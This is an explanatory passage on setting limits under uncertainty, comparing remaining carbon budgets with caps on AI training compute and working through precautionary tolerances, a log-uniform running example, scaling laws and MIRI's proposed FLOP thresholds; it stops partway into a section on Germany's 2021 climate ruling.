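# Setting compute limits when the safe total is uncertain: precautionary, expected-value and option-value rules

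## Choosing a limit before the safe total is known

Setting a limit under uncertainty means capping the use of a resource before anyone knows how much people can use without causing serious harm. The problem is well studied in climate policy, where the uncertain quantity is how much more carbon dioxide the world can emit before warming passes an agreed temperature. A newer case is AI policy, where it is how much computation a developer can use to train one model before the model becomes too dangerous.

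Setting a limit too low means losing benefits, such as energy that nobody generates or drugs that a more capable model might have helped to find, while setting it too high lets the harm happen, and some harms are irreversible. Regulators can raise a low limit next year and lose only the benefits from the meantime, but after an irreversible harm there may be nothing left to correct. This asymmetry is a reason for caution, but it doesn't settle how much. If the lost benefits are large and the harm is moderate, a very low limit can easily be the worse mistake.

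The *safe total* is the unknown amount of the resource that people can use without causing the harm the limit is meant to prevent. The *limit*, or cap, is the most a rule permits. *Overshoot* is use above the safe total. A developer or a country can obey the limit and still overshoot if the people who set the limit guessed too high.

### Carbon budgets

A fixed total suits carbon dioxide because its warming effect adds up. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026) describes long-term warming from CO2 as close to proportional to all the CO2 that people have ever emitted, with a central estimate of 0.45 °C for every 1,000 billion tonnes. Each temperature limit therefore implies a limit on total emissions, and subtracting past emissions gives the remaining carbon budget. *Opportunities and challenges in using remaining carbon budgets to guide climate policy*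 (Matthews, Tokarska and colleagues, 2020) compares this budget to a fixed sum of money, where overspending in the early years means spending less later. Net emissions must eventually fall to zero, because any steady yearly flow would use up a finite total.

Forster and colleagues put the remaining carbon budget at 130 gigatonnes from the start of 2026 for an even chance of keeping warming to 1.5 °C. The world emits about 42 gigatonnes a year, so the budget would last a little over three years at the current rate. Climate Change Tracker's *Current Remaining Carbon Budget and Trajectory* gives a budget of only 30 gigatonnes for an 83% chance, which is less than one year's emissions.

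A carbon budget is thus different from the safe total, which depends on how the climate will actually respond to further emissions, and nobody knows that exactly. The published budget is an amount that keeps warming below the chosen level with a stated probability. Moving that probability from 50% to 83% reflects a choice about risk rather than a new fact about the climate. The budget becomes a limit in the sense above only when some authority forbids emissions beyond it. Matthews and colleagues warn that people can misuse the wide range of estimates, citing the low figures to dismiss ambitious targets as impossible or the high ones to argue that there is plenty of time.

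### Training compute

Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic developers use to train an AI model, which they do by running data through it many times and adjusting the numbers inside it. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one basic calculation, such as an addition, on numbers in the format computers use for decimals. In *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues compare the total to the distance a car has travelled, and a chip's speed, in FLOP per second, to the car's speed. Slow chips that run for a long time can reach the same total as fast chips that run briefly.

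Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, estimates that training took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and 4.6 × 10^26 for xAI's Grok-3. The largest known training run on Epoch AI's undated list of key findings is Grok 4, at roughly 5 × 10^26. These figures are rough. When a developer discloses too little, Epoch AI infers the compute from the model's test scores. Checked against models with known totals, these estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. That error is large for most purposes but tolerable when the range of interest covers several factors of ten.

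According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold every year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold over the whole period. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) calculated that a single site could complete more than 20 training runs of that size each month.

Lee's figure also shows how a compute limit differs from a carbon budget. All emitters share one carbon budget, so each tonne one country emits leaves a tonne less for the rest. The limit on training compute in this comparison applies to each training run separately. Twenty runs at GPT-4's size are not equivalent to one run twenty times as large, and a cap on the size of a run does not limit the number of runs.

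There is also no agreed standard for what the total includes. Pistillo and colleagues note that most estimates cover only the final pre-training run, the long first phase in which a model learns from a broad body of data. The EU's AI Act counts more, including fine-tuning (further training on narrower material) and the generation of synthetic data. The definition matters because many improvements made after pre-training raise a model's abilities as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some as much as a twentyfold increase, for a small fraction of the cost. The total normally excludes inference compute, which is used to answer users' requests after release.

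*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) gives the usual reason for regulating by FLOP when the worry is what a model can do: people often learn what a system can do only after training it, or even after releasing it. A developer can estimate compute beforehand, but compute is only loosely related to harm. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) says training compute has only limited power to predict risk, partly because it doesn't reflect how people distribute and adopt a model. Compute has no equivalent of the figure used for carbon, 0.45 °C of warming per 1,000 gigatonnes. AlphaFold, a DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, needed very little compute by the standard of frontier language models, and Pistillo and colleagues use it to show that a compute threshold may not restrict development in some fields in practice.

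The safe total for compute can also fall over time, because algorithmic progress (better training methods) lowers the compute that a given ability requires. A training run of 10^26 FLOP three years from now could therefore produce a more dangerous model than a run of the same size today, and a FLOP limit that was low enough when regulators wrote it may become too high.

### Limits and triggers

Most of the compute figures in current law are *triggers* rather than limits. Exceeding them brings extra duties, such as reporting or testing, but is not banned. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer then takes on additional obligations but may still train and sell the model. *Beyond Training* (2026) treats this "threshold-as-trigger" pattern as broadly established among advanced economies.

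Much of the literature uses "threshold" both for a limit above which nobody may train a model and for one above which developers need a licence or must accept monitoring. This makes proposals easy to misread. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how to enforce international AI agreements, calls the first a strict threshold and the second a regulated threshold.

The right number depends on whether it triggers scrutiny or limits the size of a run. A trigger set too low leads to some paperwork and unnecessary tests, so a fair number of false alarms is acceptable. Pistillo and colleagues accordingly recommend treating compute thresholds as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny", with a mechanism for updating them. A limit set too low sacrifices the whole benefit of every larger run. If a trigger is too high, regulators fail to examine a dangerous model, whereas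 a limit that is too high permits one. The arguments below concern limits, and an argument for a low trigger doesn't automatically support a low limit.

### What a rule can take into account

Four things could bear on where to put a limit, and the competing rules differ mainly in which of them they use.

The first step in choosing a limit is to assign probabilities to possible values of the safe total, because every other calculation depends on an estimate of where the danger might start. Climate scientists derive their probabilities from physical models and a long record of observed warming. No comparable method exists for AI, so the probabilities are closer to judgement, and reasonable people may disagree about the whole shape of the distribution.

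The benefit of using more compute need not rise in proportion to the amount used. Epoch AI reports that its index of AI capabilities has climbed by a steady 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, while training compute has been multiplying. This loosely suggests that multiplying compute by a given factor brings a similar gain each time, though better training methods account for part of the gain. The index also doesn't measure how much the gain is worth to anyone.

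The loss from overshoot depends on how large the overshoot is and how permanent the damage is. Slightly exceeding a carbon budget may be repairable. Forster and colleagues consider it likely that, for small excesses, removing a tonne of CO2 undoes roughly the warming that emitting a tonne caused. Some model studies find that this symmetry weakens for larger excesses, so a large overshoot is harder to reverse than its size alone would suggest. The worst outcomes discussed for AI might not be repairable at all.

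The prospect of learning is the easiest of the four to overlook, because it concerns what people will know later. Carbon budgets show how much it can matter. The estimated budget shrank by about 370 gigatonnes between the 2021 assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which counted from 2020, and the update counting from 2026. Forster and colleagues attribute roughly 250 of those gigatonnes to emissions, and revised science explains most of the rest. The latest revision went the other way. Climate Change Tracker reports that the even-chance figure stayed at 130 gigatonnes despite another year of emissions, because human-induced warming had risen less than expected. A decision-maker who expects revisions on this scale has a reason to consider which options a limit would keep open.

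### A running example

We can apply every rule to one example with invented numbers. A regulator must set one limit, L, on the size of a training run. The safe total, S, is the size of the largest run that does not cause the harm, and it lies somewhere between 10^24 and 10^30 FLOP. Its distribution is *log-uniform*, which means that S is equally likely to fall within each of the six factors of ten in that range. For example, it has a one-in-six chance of lying between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP.

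A log-uniform distribution better represents someone who doesn't know even the order of magnitude of the safe total. A uniform distribution over FLOP would put about nine-tenths of the probability between 10^29 and 10^30, because most of the range lies there. That would amount to strong confidence that enormous runs are safe.

Each factor of ten above 10^24 brings a benefit worth v. Let x be the number of those factors that the limit allows:

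x = log10(L) − 24

The example assumes that developers use the limit fully, so the largest run is exactly as big as L. The outcome is then

- vx, if L is at or below S;
- −D, if L is above S.

In the second case, overshoot wipes out the benefits and causes a further loss D. For example, x is 2 for a limit of 10^26. If the safe total turns out to be 10^27, the outcome is worth 2v. If it turns out to be 10^25, society loses the 2v and also bears the loss D. The loss is the same whether a run is slightly above the safe total or a thousand times above it. This harsh assumption keeps the arithmetic short, but it is surely wrong for carbon, where damage grows with warming. Since v and D have no natural unit, only their ratio matters. D = 10v means the further loss equals the benefit of ten tenfold increases in the limit.

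All of these numbers are invented for the example, as is the even spread across the range. Nobody has measured the safe size of a training run. The example also holds S fixed, which leaves out algorithmic progress for now.

Developers have already trained models well inside the range, which a real regulator would certainly take into account, but the example leaves this evidence out at first so that the rules start from the same simple distribution. GPT-4's training run used about twenty times as much compute as the bottom of the range, and Grok 4's used some 500 times as much. The log-uniform distribution puts about 45% of the probability on safe totals smaller than Grok 4's run. If that run caused no harm of the relevant kind, the regulator should rule out much of the lower range, but how much depends on whether the harm would have appeared by now.

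A decision-maker who sets a *precautionary budget* chooses a risk tolerance, the largest chance of overshoot she will accept, and takes the highest limit that respects it, without using v or D. Under an *expected-value rule*, she weights the benefit and the loss by their probabilities and picks the limit with the highest expected net benefit. If experts dispute the probabilities, she can judge each limit by its worst outcome or by how it performs under several rival distributions. If she expects to learn more and an overshoot would be irreversible, she can also count *option value*, the gain from keeping a choice open, because she can raise a low limit later.

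## How uncertain the safe total is for carbon and for compute

Every rule for setting a limit needs some estimate of the safe total, even if it's only a range. For carbon, climate scientists get one from a short formula whose inputs they can mostly measure. Training compute has no such formula, and the evidence for a safe total is indirect.

### How scientists estimate a carbon budget

The near-proportional link between emissions and warming is called the *transient climate response to cumulative CO2 emissions* (TCRE). Forster and colleagues' figure of 0.45 °C per 1,000 gigatonnes is its median value. *Assessing the size and uncertainty of remaining carbon budgets* (Lamboll, Nicholls and colleagues, 2023) takes a range of 0.27 to 0.63 °C from the 2021 IPCC assessment.

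If carbon dioxide were the only thing that changed the temperature, the remaining budget would simply be the warming still allowed, divided by the TCRE. The real climate needs some corrections, and the formula that Lamboll and colleagues use is, in simplified notation,

B = (T − H − N − Z) / TCRE − F − E

where

- T is the chosen temperature limit;
- H is the warming that people have caused so far;
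- N is the further warming to expect from everything other than CO2, such as methane and airborne particles;
- Z is any warming that continues after CO2 emissions reach net zero;
- F is the CO2 from natural feedbacks that the TCRE leaves out, such as thawing permafrost;
- E is what people have emitted since the period over which scientists measured H.

For a limit of 1.5 °C, Forster and colleagues put H at 1.24 °C, the average for 2016 to 2025, and N at 0.10 °C. With Z at its central value of zero, that leaves 0.16 °C. Dividing this by 0.45 °C per 1,000 gigatonnes gives about 360 gigatonnes, counted from the middle of that decade. Subtracting the 213 gigatonnes emitted since then and another 7 for feedbacks leaves just under 140 gigatonnes. The published figure is 130, and the difference is presumably due to rounding in these inputs.

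The same sum shows that when most of a budget is gone, a modest uncertainty about the total makes the remainder very uncertain. With a TCRE of 0.27 °C the remaining budget would be about 370 gigatonnes, and with 0.63 °C it would be only 34. The TCRE varies by a little more than a factor of two, but the remaining budget varies by a factor of eleven, because the same 220 gigatonnes are subtracted in both cases.

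Forster and colleagues publish budgets for several temperature limits and probabilities. These are their figures in gigatonnes of CO2 from the start of 2026:

| Chance of staying below the limit | 1.5 °C | 1.7 °C | 2 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 480 | 1,210 | 2,300 |
| 17% | 340 | 930 | 1,800 |
| 33% | 210 | 650 | 1,310 |
| 50% | 130 | 500 | 1,050 |
| 67% | 80 | 390 | 860 |
| 83% | 30 | 300 | 690 |
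| 90% | 10 | 250 | 600 |

At current emissions of 42 gigatonnes a year, the 2 °C budget would last 25 years for a 50% chance of staying below 2 °C, and about 14 years for a 90% chance. Another research group, the Global Carbon Project, has since published a similar figure for the remaining 1.5 °C budget, 150 gigatonnes, according to the German news agency report *Weltweite CO2-Emissionen steigen* (dpa-AFX, 2026).

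### What the percentages leave out

The probabilities in the table cover only uncertainty about the TCRE. Comparing the table with earlier estimates by Lamboll and colleagues shows how much this matters. For 2 °C, they found budgets of 1,220 gigatonnes at 50%, 940 at 66% and 500 at 90%. Their abstract dates the budgets from January 2023 and their main text from 2022, a difference of about one year's emissions. Counting from the later date, the world emitted roughly 125 gigatonnes before 2026, which would lower the three budgets to about 1,095, 815 and 375.

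The even-chance estimates then agree to within 5%, but Forster and colleagues' 90% estimate is 600 gigatonnes, while the older one would by now be 375. Most of the gap comes from Z, the warming after net zero. Lamboll and colleagues treat zero as the most likely value of Z, with a standard deviation of 0.19 °C. At the median TCRE, 0.19 °C of warming is equivalent to about 420 gigatonnes of CO2. When they removed the uncertainty in Z, the even-chance budget for 2 °C rose by only 4 gigatonnes, but the 90% budget rose by 172.

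So a government that adopted the 600-gigatonne figure as its limit would accept more than the stated 10% chance of passing 2 °C. Forster and colleagues note that some high-probability budgets for lower temperatures become negative once the other uncertainties are included, which would mean that past emissions had already committed the world to that warming. In the 2023 assessment, the even-chance budget for 1.5 °C was 250 gigatonnes, with a range (17% to 83%) from 840 down to −170.

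If the climate cools slightly after net zero, the cooling may come too late to lower peak warming, so only the unfavourable half of the uncertainty in Z would count. Lamboll and colleagues found that this case cut the carbon budget for an even chance of staying within 1.5 °C by more than a third, the largest effect of any single change they tested.

The term for other gases, N, is uncertain in a different way, because it depends partly on physics and partly on what people do. Airborne particles from burning fossil fuels cool the planet, and when modellers revised the historical record of those particles, the 1.5 °C budget in one widely used climate model fell by over 100 gigatonnes. Human choices add further uncertainty. Agriculture will keep emitting methane, for example, and nobody knows how far governments will cut those emissions. Across different models and assumptions about society,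 Lamboll and colleagues obtained 1.5 °C budgets from 80 to 490 gigatonnes. Better measurements wouldn't settle the whole range, because the safe total for CO2 partly depends on future policy towards other gases.

Observations can still narrow the physical part of the uncertainty. *New approach narrows uncertainty in future warming and the remaining carbon budget* (2025), a release from Japan's National Institute for Environmental Studies, describes a comparison of 20 climate models with the warming observed between 1980 and 2014. Many of the models simulated too much warming for the CO2 that people emitted. When the researchers gave more weight to the models that matched the record, their estimate of the 2 °C budget from 2020 onward rose from 352 billion to 459 billion tonnes of carbon, and its 5% to 95% range narrowed from 2–702 billion to 251–666 billion.

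Those figures count only the weight of the carbon. CO2 weighs 44/12 times as much as the carbon it contains, so the revised estimate is about 1,680 gigatonnes of CO2, with a range of 920 to 2,440, and the old one about 1,290, with a range of 10 to 2,570. The range narrowed by about 40%, nearly all of it at the bottom, which helps a cautious decision-maker, who looks mainly at the low end. After subtracting the roughly 250 gigatonnes emitted between 2020 and 2026, the new central estimate would be about 1,430, well above the 1,050 in the table. The two aren't directly comparable, because the NIES estimates come from scenarios of very high emissions, whereas a carbon budget assumes that emissions fall to net zero.

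### Why scaling laws don't locate the danger

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants to halt the development of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until developers can do it safely. Its paper *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains the reasoning behind a proposed ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP. According to the paper, nobody knows how much compute it would take to train a superintelligence, an automated AI researcher or a model with any other notable dangerous ability.

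What researchers can predict is a model's *loss*. A language model gives a probability to every possible next word in a text. The cross-entropy loss is the average of −ln p over text that the model hasn't seen in training, where p is the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. If p were always one quarter, the loss would be ln 4, or about 1.4. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues documented how the loss falls as pre-training compute C grows. Roughly, it follows a power law:

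loss = a × C^(−b)

where a and b are constants that researchers fit to the results of training runs. If b were 0.05, ten times as much compute would lower the loss by about 11%. Developers use these *scaling laws* to forecast how a large model will perform from small experiments.

However, a low loss doesn't show what a model can do, because loss is an average over all kinds of text and a dangerous skill may affect very little of it. Suppose that one word in 100,000 depends on knowledge of a certain laboratory technique, and that a larger model raises the probability it assigns to those words from one in a thousand to one in two. The model would go from almost no skill to something like competence, but its average loss would fall by only 0.00006, so a forecaster who saw only the loss curve couldn't notice the improvement.

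MIRI mentions two ways to connect loss to something that matters. Researchers can work out how hard it would be to tell the model's writing from a person's at a given loss, or they can show that loss, or compute itself, correlates with scores on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability. The second way helps only if the benchmark resembles real work, which MIRI considers notoriously difficult to ensure. Someone would still have to judge what level of real-world ability is dangerous, which depends partly on how well society can defend itself.

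Scaling laws also assume a fixed training method and data quality, and both are improving quickly. MIRI thinks solid predictions might become possible if a halt stopped progress in both. This is a little like the problem with methane, because how well anyone can estimate the safe total depends partly on a policy that governments haven't yet adopted.

Even a finished model is hard to assess. Testers may not discover everything it can do, and its test results may not predict how it behaves in real use. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* describes the scientific foundations of modern AI as immature and says the field lacks a rigorous science of evaluation. So when a developer completes a record-breaking training run and nothing terrible happens, a regulator gets only limited evidence about the safe total.

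### Compute spent after pre-training

A limit on pre-training would miss other ways of turning compute into ability. Pistillo and colleagues describe techniques applied after pre-training that can improve a model as much as a fivefold to twentyfold increase in training compute would. A single overlooked technique could therefore change the effective size of a training run by more than the whole range of the 2 °C carbon budget, which is 3.8 times as large at 10% as at 90%. Someone could also apply the technique to a model that regulators had already judged safe. MIRI's proposed agreement therefore separately bans post-training above 10^23 FLOP, including on models that already exist.

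Inference compute makes the safe total even harder to define. A user can let a model reason for longer before it answers, or have it attempt a problem many times. If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, and a user who can recognise a correct solution can then pick it out. The same trained model may therefore be harmless when its user can afford one attempt but dangerous when its user can afford thousands. Extra compute helps much more on some tasks than on others, and it helps much less when nobody can check the answers. MIRI says researchers understand the effects of post-training and inference compute less well than those of pre-training.

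The safe size of a training run, S in the running example, therefore depends on what people do with the model afterwards. A regulator could set S low enough to account for heavy post-training and inference, or limit those separately.

### Biological anchors and what followed

The best-known attempt at a probability distribution over the compute needed for very advanced AI, now mainly of historical interest, is a draft report that Ajeya Cotra published in 2020 while at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. She estimated when developers would be able to train a "transformative" model, one with an effect on the world comparable to the industrial revolution. She had no trend in AI abilities that she could extrapolate to such a model, so she used comparisons with biology. Her estimates ranged from roughly 10^24 FLOP, the computation that a human brain performs between birth and adulthood,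 to roughly 10^41 FLOP, the computation that all animal nervous systems performed over the course of evolution. She gave most weight to estimates in between, which combined the size of the brain with assumptions about how much data a model of that size would need.

These anchors span 17 orders of magnitude, and all of them assumed the training methods of 2020. They also concern transformative AI, but a model could be dangerous well before it was transformative, for example by helping with one kind of weapon, or it could be transformative and reasonably safe. Two years later, Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040.

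GPT-4's training run has since passed the lowest anchor, which is also the bottom of the range in the running example. It used better methods than those of 2020, but the model did not cause an industrial revolution. Nobody can test the highest anchor, which is about 200 trillion times the size of Grok 4's run, but regulators now seem to have little reason to give it much weight. MIRI reports that AI companies have begun to say they can't rule out that their models give novices substantial help with biological or chemical weapons. It also cites anecdotal evidence that AI is speeding up AI development inside the companies, and OpenAI's plan to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

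Large runs that caused no catastrophe are evidence against a very low safe total, and signs of dangerous abilities in the resulting models are evidence against a very high one. Neither kind of evidence gives a FLOP figure. When MIRI set out its reasoning, it believed frontier models were not yet dangerous in the relevant sense but might be close to some of the abilities that worried it.

### Emissions add up and training runs don't

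All emitters share one carbon budget, so the safe total for CO2 is a world total. A limit on training compute applies to each run, because the compute used to train one model mostly adds to that model alone. A world total would be a poor substitute. An allowance of, say, 10^27 FLOP a year would permit either a thousand runs of 10^24 FLOP or two the size of Grok 4's, which could pose very different dangers.

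A limit on each run also has a weakness, because it relies on size being what makes a run harmful. In the running example, every run has the same S, so the thousandth run below it is as safe as the first. Suppose instead that each permitted run had a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing something harmful, through bad data or careless training. With 200 independent runs, the chance of at least one harmful outcome would be about 18%. The regulator would then have a reason to limit the number of runs as well as their size.

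Total compute also matters for other reasons. Developers learn how to train better models by running many small experiments, and what they learn reduces the compute everyone needs to reach a given level of ability. The chips that trained a model can also run many copies of it. Someone who worries mainly about research progress, or about large numbers of AI systems acting together, should care about the world's stock of chips at least as much as about the largest training run.

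A limit on the size of computing clusters can also limit the size of training runs. MIRI calculates that a cluster of 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip, would need 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP. A rule that kept every unmonitored cluster below 16 H100s would therefore keep runs on those clusters below 10^24 FLOP, unless someone waited more than two years or found a way to link clusters together.

Regulators would also have to define a training run. A developer could stop at the limit, save the model and resume training later, so regulators would have to decide whether both stages count towards the same limit. Carbon accounting is also disputed, for example over forests and land use, but splitting a tonne of CO2 in two doesn't change its effect.

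### A chosen temperature and a suspected danger

The countries that signed the Paris Agreement chose its temperature goals, which Climate Change Tracker gives as holding warming "well below 2°C" while pursuing efforts to limit it to 1.5 °C. Calculating a carbon budget for 1.5 °C doesn't require assuming that this temperature is a sharp line between safety and disaster. Climate scientists suspect that the climate has real thresholds, such as a point beyond which an ice sheet can't recover, but the published budgets don't depend on locating them. Once governments have chosen a temperature, scientists can mostly work out the safe total from physics.

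People suspect that the danger rises sharply at some level of compute above that of today's models, perhaps when a model can carry out AI research without human help, and they want a limit below that point. Nobody chose this threshold, and there could be several for different harms. The danger might also rise gradually, in which case the single S in the running example is a simplification.

MIRI considers an alternative aim that is closer to a temperature target. Someone worried about job losses, for example, might want no model ever to exceed the abilities of existing ones. People would choose that level, and they could estimate from existing models roughly how much compute it takes to reach it, so the remaining uncertainty would be about training methods. MIRI's own aim is to prevent superintelligence. It doesn't know how far above the current frontier superintelligence lies, so it recommends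 staying below the frontier as a precaution.

Climate scientists can also measure how close warming is to 1.5 °C. Forster and colleagues estimate that human-caused warming was 1.37 °C in 2025 and is rising by 0.27 °C a decade. At that rate, it would reach 1.5 °C around 2030. A compute regulator can find out the size of the latest run, but has no comparable way to measure how much more compute would be safe.

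### The width of the two ranges

The 2 °C budgets that Forster and colleagues give at the 10% and 90% levels differ by a factor of 3.8, and those in the NIES study at the 5% and 95% levels differ by a factor of 2.7. For 1.5 °C, the factor in the table is 48, mostly because the budget is nearly gone. The two 1.5 °C budgets differ by 470 gigatonnes, or about 0.2 °C of warming at the median TCRE.

In the running example, the middle 80% of the distribution for compute spans 4.8 orders of magnitude, so its top is about 63,000 times its bottom. This width is an assumption, but it is far narrower than the span of Cotra's anchors, and no one has published a measurement that would justify narrowing it to a factor of four. An estimate of the 2 °C carbon budget that was ten times too high would fall far outside the ranges above, while a tenfold error about compute would cover only about a fifth of the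 middle 80% on a log scale.

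## Precautionary budgets: fixing the accepted chance of overshoot

A regulator who sets a precautionary budget needs only a probability distribution for the safe total, S, and a risk tolerance, ρ, which is the chance of overshoot she accepts. Her limit is the largest L for which

P(S < L) ≤ ρ

If ρ is 10%, for instance, she finds the amount that has a 10% chance of being too much and sets that as the limit. Forster and colleagues' carbon budgets already work this way. Their budget for a 90% chance of staying below 2 °C is the precautionary budget with ρ at 10%.

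The rule is simple because it uses only one point of the distribution, but it also discards a lot of information. At a tolerance of 10%, the limit is the same whether the safe total in the other 90% of cases is slightly above it or a thousand times above it.

### Van der Ploeg's safe carbon budget

A short derivation of such a budget comes from van der Ploeg (2018), in *The safe carbon budget*. He starts from the near-proportional link between emissions and warming:

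W = α + R × E

where

- W is peak warming;
- E is the CO2 that people emit from 2015 onwards, measured by the weight of its carbon;
- R is the warming per trillion tonnes of carbon, which is the TCRE in different units;
- α is the peak warming that the equation gives for no further emissions, 1.276 °C.

Only R is uncertain. Van der Ploeg gives it a lognormal distribution with a mean of 2 °C and a standard deviation of about 0.5 °C, so the logarithm of R follows a bell curve and R is never negative.

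Warming stays below a target T as long as R is smaller than (T − α)/E. The more people emit, the smaller R has to be, and the less likely that is. The budget is therefore the amount of emissions at which R has exactly a chance ρ of being too large. If R_ρ is the value that R has a chance ρ of exceeding, then

L = (T − α) / R_ρ

For a target of 2 °C, the top of the fraction is 0.724 °C. At a tolerance of 10%, R_ρ is

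2 × exp(1.28 × 0.25 − 0.25²/2) ≈ 2.67 °C

Here 0.25 is the standard deviation of the logarithm of R. A quantity that follows a bell curve has a 10% chance of being more than 1.28 standard deviations above its mean. The subtracted term keeps the average of R at 2 °C. Dividing 0.724 by 2.67 gives 0.271 trillion tonnes of carbon, or 994 gigatonnes of CO2.

These are van der Ploeg's budgets in gigatonnes of CO2 from 2015 onwards:

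| Risk tolerance | 2 °C | 1.5 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty ignored | 1,327 | 411 |
| One third | 1,228 | 381 |
| 10% | 994 | 308 |
| 1% | 766 | 238 |

The top row gives the budget for the case where R is certain to equal its mean. Under van der Ploeg's distribution, that budget has about a 45% chance of overshoot, so a government that ignores the uncertainty still takes a fairly large risk.

Tightening the tolerance from one third to 1% cuts the 2 °C budget by 38%, or about eleven years of emissions at the current rate. Lowering the target from 2 °C to 1.5 °C cuts the budget by 69% at any tolerance. For carbon, the choice of temperature therefore affects the budget more than the choice of tolerance, at least within the range people usually consider.

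The budget also depends on which studies are used to estimate R. With a lower estimate from other studies, a mean of 1.45 °C, van der Ploeg gets a 2 °C budget of 1,305 gigatonnes at a tolerance of 10%, which is more than his main estimate allows at a tolerance of one third. He also treats α as known and leaves out greenhouse gases other than CO2. As with warming after net zero, leaving out these uncertainties matters most for a cautious budget, so the real chance of overshoot at 766 gigatonnes is probably above 1%.

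When the accepted chance of overshoot is fixed, a cautious budget also depends on the width of the distribution, so it can change even if the central estimate doesn't. A post on the Norwegian site Energi og Klima gives an example based on a study that narrowed the likely range of the climate's sensitivity by 60% while leaving the central estimate about the same. If the TCRE became more certain in the same proportion, the remaining budget for a 66% chance of staying below 2 °C would rise from 820 to 1,250 gigatonnes, while the budget for a 50% chance would not change.

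### The same tolerances applied to compute

In the running example, a limit that allows x of the six factors of ten above 10^24 FLOP has an x/6 chance of being too high. Setting x/6 equal to the tolerance gives

L = 10^(24 + 6ρ)

| Risk tolerance | Limit in FLOP | Compared with GPT-4's training run |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10^24.06, or 1.1 × 10^24 | about one eighteenth |
| 10% | 10^24.6, or 4 × 10^24 | about one fifth |
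| One third | 10^26 | about 5 times |
| One half | 10^27 | about 48 times |

Tightening the tolerance from one third to 1% lowers the compute limit by a factor of 87, whereas the same change lowered the carbon budget by a factor of 1.6. The difference is entirely due to the widths of the two distributions. For the compute limit to fall by only a factor of 1.6, the range of possible safe totals would have to span a factor of about four instead of a million.

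Climate negotiators who disagree about whether to accept a one-third or a 1% chance of failure are still discussing broadly similar futures, in which the world gives up fossil fuels within decades. With compute, the same disagreement determines whether developers may train models several times the size of GPT-4 or only far smaller ones. Because so much depends on the tolerance a regulator chooses, she has to be able to defend it in much more detail, and there is no obvious source for that figure yet.

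A low tolerance also makes the limit depend on the part of the distribution that people know least about. Suppose the regulator decides the safe total might be as low as 10^23, and spreads the probability evenly over seven factors of ten. At a tolerance of one half, her limit falls from 10^27 to 10^26.5, a factor of about three. At 1%, it falls from 10^24.06 to 10^23.07, a factor of almost ten, because the limit at that tolerance is always just above the lowest value she considers possible.

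Narrowing the range raises a cautious regulator's limit. If research showed that the safe total lay between 10^26 and 10^28, the median would still be 10^27, but the limit at a tolerance of 10% would rise about 40-fold, from 10^24.6 to 10^26.2. A cautious regulator therefore has more to gain from better evidence than one who accepts a 50% chance of overshoot.

### Where risk tolerances come from

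The one-third chance of overshoot accepted in climate policy comes largely from how scientists report their confidence. The IPCC defines "likely" as a probability of at least 66%, so when it calculated how much CO2 the world could emit and still be likely to stay below 2 °C, the resulting budget allowed about a one-third chance of exceeding that limit.

In the Cancún Agreements of 2010, governments aimed to hold warming below 2 °C, and in the Paris Agreement of 2015 "well below 2°C", but they specified no probability in either. *The cumulative carbon budget and its implications* (Millar, Allen and colleagues) reports that the IPCC's 2014 synthesis put total emissions since 1870 at about 2,900 gigatonnes for a better than 66% chance of staying below 2 °C. People had emitted about 1,900 gigatonnes by 2011, and many analyses then took the remaining 1,000 as the amount the world was allowed to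 emit.

That round number depends on the accepted chance of overshoot. For warming from CO2 alone, the IPCC gave total budgets of 5,760 gigatonnes of CO2 for a 33% chance of staying within the warming limit, 4,440 for 50% and 3,670 for 66%. Millar and colleagues calculate that after subtracting past emissions, the 50% budget left 695 gigatonnes of carbon in 2011 and the 66% budget left 485. Accepting a 50% chance instead of 66% would have raised the remaining allowance by more than 40%.

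A one-in-three chance of failure would be shocking for a bridge or an aircraft. It may be easier to accept for a temperature target because warming of 2.1 °C is not very different from 1.9 °C. But a convention that suits carbon budgets may not suit a danger that might arrive all at once.

The word "well" in the Paris text could mean either a lower temperature or a higher probability of success, and to some extent the two are interchangeable. By van der Ploeg's formula, a target of 1.75 °C with a tolerance of one third gives a budget of about 800 gigatonnes, and so does a target of 2 °C with a tolerance of just under 2%. Judging how cautious a carbon budget is therefore requires both the target and the tolerance.

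*Planetary boundaries* follow another convention. Johan Rockström and colleagues proposed them in 2009 as limits on nine kinds of human pressure on the planet, including climate change, freshwater use and biodiversity loss. For each one, researchers estimate a zone of uncertainty in which a dangerous threshold may lie and set the boundary at its safe end. In a 2015 update, the zone for carbon dioxide in the air ran from 350 to 450 parts per million, so the boundary was 350, a level the world had passed in the late 1980s.

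This resembles a precautionary budget with a tolerance close to zero. In the running example, it would put the limit at 10^24 FLOP, the bottom of the range. MIRI proposes the same number for a similar reason. Nobody has to state a probability, which makes the method easier to use when the evidence is poor, but the result then depends on how pessimistic the researchers were when they drew the bottom of the zone.

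A tolerance for overshoot that seems strict for one hazard may be lax for several together. If someone accepted a 10% chance of overshoot for each of nine boundaries, and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one overshoot would be 61%.

### The German ruling on an uncertain budget

Courts have had to decide what legal force such a budget has. In 2021, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled on complaints that the country's 2019 climate law allowed too many emissions. The law required emissions to fall at least 55% below 1990 levels by 2030 and limited how much each sector could emit until then.

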